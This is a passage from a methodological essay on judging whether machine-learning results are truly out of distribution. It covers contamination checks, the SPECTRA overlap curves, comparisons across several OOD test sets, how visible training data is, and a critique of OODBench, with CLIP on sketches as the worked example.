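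### What a low overlap rules out

Several 2026 papers treat low overlap as evidence that nothing leaked. *SRPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for reasoning, reports no shared 8-grams between its training data and 1,200 competition problems, and calls the result on those problems a "contamination-free reference point". The check shows only that no run of eight tokens from those problems occurs in the training set, which could still contain a reworded or translated version of every problem. A match doesn't prove leakage either. The check's only three matches, all in another benchmark, were stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

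*Tmax* (2026), on training agents to use a command line, finds no 13-gram in common between its training tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and describes the overlap as negligible. That is correct for the wording, but word matching missed almost three-quarters of the rewritten tasks in NVIDIA's test on the next version of the benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, is more careful, warning that the similar 8-gram filter it describes will not find paraphrased or translated items.

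Using several measures helps only if they can detect different things. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang, 2026) describes a system that takes notes on chess videos and then answers questions about other videos. The paper compares 110 test questions with the training questions and subtitles by two-word overlap, Jaccard overlap and two kinds of similarity based on word counts. No question reached 0.8 on any measure, and the paper concludes that direct reuse of training text cannot explain the results. The scores do rule out near-verbatim questions, but the two list-flattening texts would also pass this check easily, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.11. Both sets of videos cover the same 12 chess openings, so the same advice could appear in both in different words. The test questions measure learning about familiar openings from new videos,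 which is reasonable to test but is not evidence about unfamiliar openings.

An average or a general impression of low overlap can also hide copies. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) tests a filter for unsafe requests on datasets other than the one it was trained on. For each test request, it reports the highest Jaccard overlap with any training request, which is a text version of nearest-neighbour similarity. In one test set, AEGIS 2.0, 10.2% of requests scored 0.9 or higher against the training data from WildGuardMix, although the paper describes the overlap as low for all combinations of datasets. The figure was still 8.8% with word pairs instead of single words, so most of these requests are probably near-copies. Scoring the model again without them would show how much they affect its results.

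Translating a test set can hide its overlap with the training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on another safety filter, describes a Russian test set of which at least 27.1% overlaps with the training data. An English translation of the same items has a low measured overlap, but the report rightly concludes that this does not make the English set independent of the training data.

Low embedding similarity is better evidence than low word overlap that two texts pose different problems, because a good encoder can match paraphrases and translations. But a few texts with low similarity may still be duplicates. If only one in a million were, a collection of 350 million texts, roughly the number Spiesberger and colleagues searched, would contain about 350 duplicates of each test item.

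Some leaks don't involve text that resembles the test item. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways benchmarks leak, distinguishes overlap with an item from overlap with its source material or its outcome. The training data may include the article a quiz question was based on, or a news report of the event a forecasting question is about. A model may also find the answer during the test, for example through a web search. An auditor who only compares test questions with training questions will miss all of these leaks.

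## Report the result, and say what closed training data leave unknown

Auditors of images or text often report one accuracy on one test set and describe the set as OOD. That accuracy depends on how much similarity they allowed between training and test data, and readers cannot tell what it would have been under a stricter or looser limit. A curve of accuracy against similarity shows how the result changes with the limit.

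### Plot accuracy against overlap

Biologists have long faced this problem, because related organisms have similar genes and a random split puts close relatives in both the training and test sets. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPECTRA, a method for measuring the problem's effect. The user first defines when two samples count as alike for the task. Two proteins might be alike if they match at more than 30% of aligned positions, and two variants of one gene if they share a mutation. Cross-split overlap is the share of test samples with at least one such match in the training set.

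SPECTRA then produces a series of splits with less and less overlap:

1. Link every pair of samples that count as alike.
2. Put the samples in random order, keep the first, and delete each sample linked to it with probability p, called the spectral parameter.
3. Do the same with the next remaining sample, and continue to the end of the list.
4. Use 80% of the kept samples for training and 20% for testing.
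5. Train the model on this split and test it.

At p = 0 nothing is deleted and the split is random, while at p = 1 no two kept samples are alike, so the overlap is zero. Ektefaie and colleagues raised p in steps of 0.05 and made three splits at each value, for a total of 63 training runs per model and dataset. The spectral performance curve plots test performance against p, and the area under it summarizes performance in one number.

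In this invented example, models A and B tie on the random split, where every test item has a match.

| Overlap | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 86% | 80% | 72% | 62% | 78.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 82% | 70% | 52% | 30% | 66.0% |
| Model C | 98% | 92% | 82% | 66% | 50% | 78.5% |

A and B would score the same on a benchmark with a random split, although A is right twice as often as B on items without a match. The area differs between A and B, but it is the same for A and C even though C is 12 points worse than A at zero overlap, so the area is a poor substitute for the curve.

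A real example is predicting resistance to rifampicin, a tuberculosis drug. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only about 0.5 at zero overlap. The area under its curve of score against overlap was still 0.86. Two more complex models stayed above 0.7 at zero overlap. Earlier success with models like logistic regression had supported commercial genetic tests, which were later found to misclassify many patients in regions where other mutations are common.

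A published benchmark usually gives only one point on such a curve. In one protein benchmark, 97% of test samples in the "family" split had a match in training, compared with 71% in the "superfamily" split, and the accuracy of two models fell by half from the first split to the second.

The horizontal axis should show measured overlap instead of p. Setting p = 0.475 gave 71% overlap on that benchmark but 52% on another, so the areas for two datasets may cover different ranges of overlap. Splits with a high p also contain less data because the procedure deletes samples, and having less data can by itself lower performance. Training on random subsets of the same sizes would measure this effect.

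Ektefaie and colleagues also found that results could vary widely at the same p. For one model of rifampicin resistance, the standard deviation was about 0.1 at the lowest overlaps. The model did worse when the training and test mutations covered different stretches of the gene, which the chosen definition of similarity did not capture. Plotting every run as a separate point shows this variation.

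SPECTRA draws a new test set for each split, so the difficulty of the test can change along the curve. In *SpanSeq*, Ferrer Florensa, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues (2024) avoided this by first setting aside a test set with no close relatives in the remaining data. They then divided the rest in several ways: at random, with similar sequences kept together, and with similar sequences deliberately spread out. They evaluated the models trained on each version on that same test set.

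### What to do when retraining is too expensive

Doing 63 training runs would take about 18,000 hours of data-centre GPU time if each run used as much as the average CLIP model in the 2024 style-removal study. Nobody outside the developer can retrain a closed model.

For a finished model with open training data, the auditor can instead plot accuracy against nearest-neighbour similarity without any further training. The plot should include the control model and calibration anchors described earlier, and the number of images at each similarity level. If the budget allows a few training runs, the auditor can also train models on three or four small datasets with different amounts of the test style, to check whether the curve reflects the training data or the difficulty of the images.

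New splits don't remove what a model learned in pretraining. Ektefaie and colleagues tested ESM2, a protein model pretrained on a large public database, on five tasks. The area under its curve ranged from 0.26 to 0.91 and tended to be higher for tasks whose data were more similar to the database (a rank correlation of 0.9). The tasks were scored on two different scales, with guessing scoring 0.5 on one and 0 on the other, so the difference in scales may explain part of the pattern. A second comparison, of four other protein models on five datasets, gave the same correlation. Ferrer Florensa and colleagues used an older version of one of their models because the newer version was pretrained and they could not control its pretraining data.

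### Use more than one OOD test set

A curve measured on sketches describes performance only on sketches. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues examined whether success on one OOD test set predicts success on another in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025). They fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on one of two datasets and tested it on seven others. The table shows results for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI. Guessing scores 50%.

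| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Someone who tested only on SciTail would prefer OPT by 16 points, and someone who tested only on PAWS would prefer OLMo2 by 20.

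Scores on two OOD test sets can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved the model at several points t during fine-tuning and fitted a curve f_d that predicts accuracy on test set d from in-distribution accuracy. The residual is the part that the curve doesn't explain:

e_d(t) = OOD accuracy on d at t − f_d(in-distribution accuracy at t).

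If in-distribution accuracy at some point predicts 60% on one test set and 55% on another, and the model scores 64% and 52%, the residuals are +4 and −3. The partial correlation of two test sets is the correlation between their residuals over all saved points:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e_d₁, e_d₂).

Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. The partial correlation between the same two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations.

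Scores on two test sets can fluctuate independently during fine-tuning even if the same models end up doing best on both, so this method does not test whether good models are good everywhere. The study covers only one task, and its tests for whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining were mostly inconclusive. But the table alone shows that one OOD test set can mislead. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) recommends matching OOD tests to the intended application, which is sensible for images too. A developer who expects users to upload sketches, paintings and doodles should report a score for each, since an average could hide a failure on doodles.

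### State which training data are visible

The pretraining of ESM2 and OPT raises the question of which training data a claim refers to. Wang and colleagues define an input x as OOD for training stage k if x is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

p_k(x) < τ_k,

where p_k is the probability distribution of the stage's data and τ_k is a chosen threshold. They call an input OOD for the whole model if it is OOD for at least one stage that matters to the task. This helps to diagnose failures. If a coding request in an unusual format is familiar from pretraining but not from instruction tuning, the model may know the answer and still fail to follow the instruction.

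The rule is too lenient for a claim of generalization. Suppose a developer pretrains CLIP on LAION and fine-tunes it on photographs. A sketch is OOD for the fine-tuning stage, but the model has already trained on millions of drawings. A claim about unseen styles requires the style to be absent from the training data at every stage, including the data used to train any network that supplied the initial weights.

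Wang and colleagues also grade how much outsiders can observe of each stage's data. The examples and the last column are additions.

| Grade | What outsiders have | Example | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observable | A representative sample | CLIP trained on LAION-400M | How common a style is; with the whole dataset, also which test images have copies |
| Partially observable | Summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset | OpenAI's CLIP | That some kinds of data are present, if the subset contains them |
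| Unobservable | No sample | A model whose developer discloses nothing | Accuracy, but not whether the test is OOD |

Even a representative sample of the training data can miss a rare copy of a test example, as the earlier calculation for random samples showed. A model's overall grade is that of its least observable training stage, because undisclosed fine-tuning data could contain the test set.

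### Can open models stand in for closed ones?

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to get around closed training data by reasoning from open models. Their benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, such as whether a photograph contains a book. The photographs are ordinary and come from four public datasets, but pairing them with inconspicuous or unusual objects is supposed to make the items OOD. Two networks, CLIP and BLIP-2, select the pairs by flagging objects that score low for the image or rank below another category. The harder half of the benchmark contains the pairs that both networks flag.

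First, Lin and colleagues applied the same selection to training photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and searched the training annotations of 50 open models for the selected objects. They were confident that no more than 5% of the pairs appeared for 49 models, and no more than 2% for only 27. Next, they used MMD to show that the pairs from COCO's training photographs are distributed like those in the benchmark. Finally, they showed that two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini, lose about as much accuracy on the benchmark as open models do, and concluded that the pairs are OOD for the closed models too.

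The first step counts a pair as seen only if an annotation of that same photograph mentions the object. A model could have trained on thousands of other photographs with a labelled book on a shelf. The search therefore checks for sample contamination, but the conclusion is about the whole training distribution.

Lin and colleagues also infer, with 95% confidence, that at least 89% of comparable open models would pass the 5% limit. Their inference assumes the 50 models are independent, but many share training data, and four of the 14 model series are versions of InternVL. Even a sound estimate for open models would not apply to closed models, whose developers may have bought more detailed annotations.

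The last step is the weakest, because accuracy can fall for many reasons. Lin and colleagues themselves tested nine models on difficult COCO items that they regard as in-distribution. The table shows five of those models.

| Model | Ordinary items | OODBench, harder half | Difficult in-distribution items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 70.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini | 91.9% | 66.8% | 85.9% |
| InternVL2, 8 billion parameters | 92.8% | 65.2% | 85.1% |
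| LLaVA-NeXT, 8 billion | 89.9% | 74.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 95.9% | 78.3% | 64.3% |

Five of the nine models lost more accuracy on the difficult in-distribution items than on OODBench. Lin and colleagues reply that the losses on OODBench are more uniform across models and follow a different pattern, and that only 206 of the 5,079 OODBench pairs from COCO are also in the difficult set. But the difficult items were selected with an object detector and the OODBench pairs with CLIP and BLIP-2, so the two sets could contain different kinds of difficulty even if both kinds were present in the training data.

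The comparison of closed with open models is also generous. Lin and colleagues had results for eight open models but used the average loss of only two, both InternVL models, as the reference. They also allowed a difference as large as the variation between those two. On precision, one of five measures, GPT-4o's difference could be as high as 9.58 points, just under the limit of 9.62.

OODBench is useful evidence that these models overlook inconspicuous objects, whatever they were trained on. Open datasets are better evidence of what closed datasets contain than of what they lack. If sketches are common in LAION, another large web crawl very probably has them too. But a closed dataset could also include styles missing from LAION, through licensed archives, user uploads or generated images.

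### New test data

A test made after training ended avoids some of this uncertainty, even when the training data cannot be inspected. An auditor could pay artists for 500 new pencil sketches and keep them offline. If the developer has not updated the model since, its training data cannot contain copies of the sketches, so the model cannot have memorized the answers.

Being new doesn't make the sketches OOD in style. The model may have trained on millions of other drawings, and a new drawing of a dog can look much like an old one. The same is true of text, since a problem written yesterday can be a semantic duplicate of one from years ago.

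A model may score lower on new sketches than on published ones because it memorized the published ones or because the new ones are harder. This comparison therefore also needs a control model with known training data.

Synthetic images give the auditor more control over what changes. A program can draw every object in the same invented style at several strengths, which produces a curve without retraining. But the curve plots accuracy against the strength of the style, not against similarity to the training data. As with LAION-C, strong distortions may remove information, and the style may already exist on the web. Images from a generator are riskier, because the generator probably learned to draw sketches from similar web data and may reproduce some of it.

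### A filled-in report for sketches

The table reports the 2023 pruning experiment on ImageNet-Sketch, with figures from both studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | CLIP recognizes sketches without close matches in its training data |
| Evaluated model | CLIP ViT-B/32, trained from scratch |
| Reference training set | LAION-200M plus ImageNet-Train; one training stage, fully observable |
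| Test set | ImageNet-Sketch, 50,889 images; about 5% are natural images |
| Unit | Single images, without captions |
| Measuring encoder | CLIP ViT-B/16+, from the same family as the evaluated model; no check with an unrelated encoder |
| Threshold | For each sketch, its similarity to the nearest image in ImageNet-Train |
| Error rates | Unknown; no planted copies or lookalikes to measure missed matches |
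| Curve | For a LAION-trained CLIP before pruning, from about 35% accuracy at a similarity of 0.38 to 69% near 1; no control for difficulty |
| Removal of close matches | 8.3 million images deleted; accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%; one run, no random deletion of the same size |
| Test style left in training | At least 13.3 million renditions |
| Removal of the style | In a separate experiment with 57 million images, average accuracy on seven rendition tests was 22.0% without renditions and 40.7% with a random sample |

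The strongest wording this evidence allows is "We deleted every LAION image that a related CLIP network placed closer to a test sketch than that sketch's nearest ImageNet image. CLIP trained on the remaining images still classified 44.8% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, but those images included at least 13 million drawings and other renditions."

The separate experiment supports the sentence "A CLIP model trained on 57 million images, an estimated 97% to 99% of them natural, averaged 22.0% on seven rendition tests." The claim "CLIP generalizes to sketches out of distribution" goes too far, because readers will take it to mean that the model had not trained on sketches.

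For OpenAI's original CLIP, outsiders would have to leave most of the table blank. OpenAI could fill in several rows without releasing the dataset, for instance by publishing the histogram of nearest-neighbour similarities and the share of renditions in a random, hand-labelled sample. Until then, an accurate report would read: "OpenAI's CLIP classifies 42.3% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly. Its training images are not public, but they very probably include sketches."
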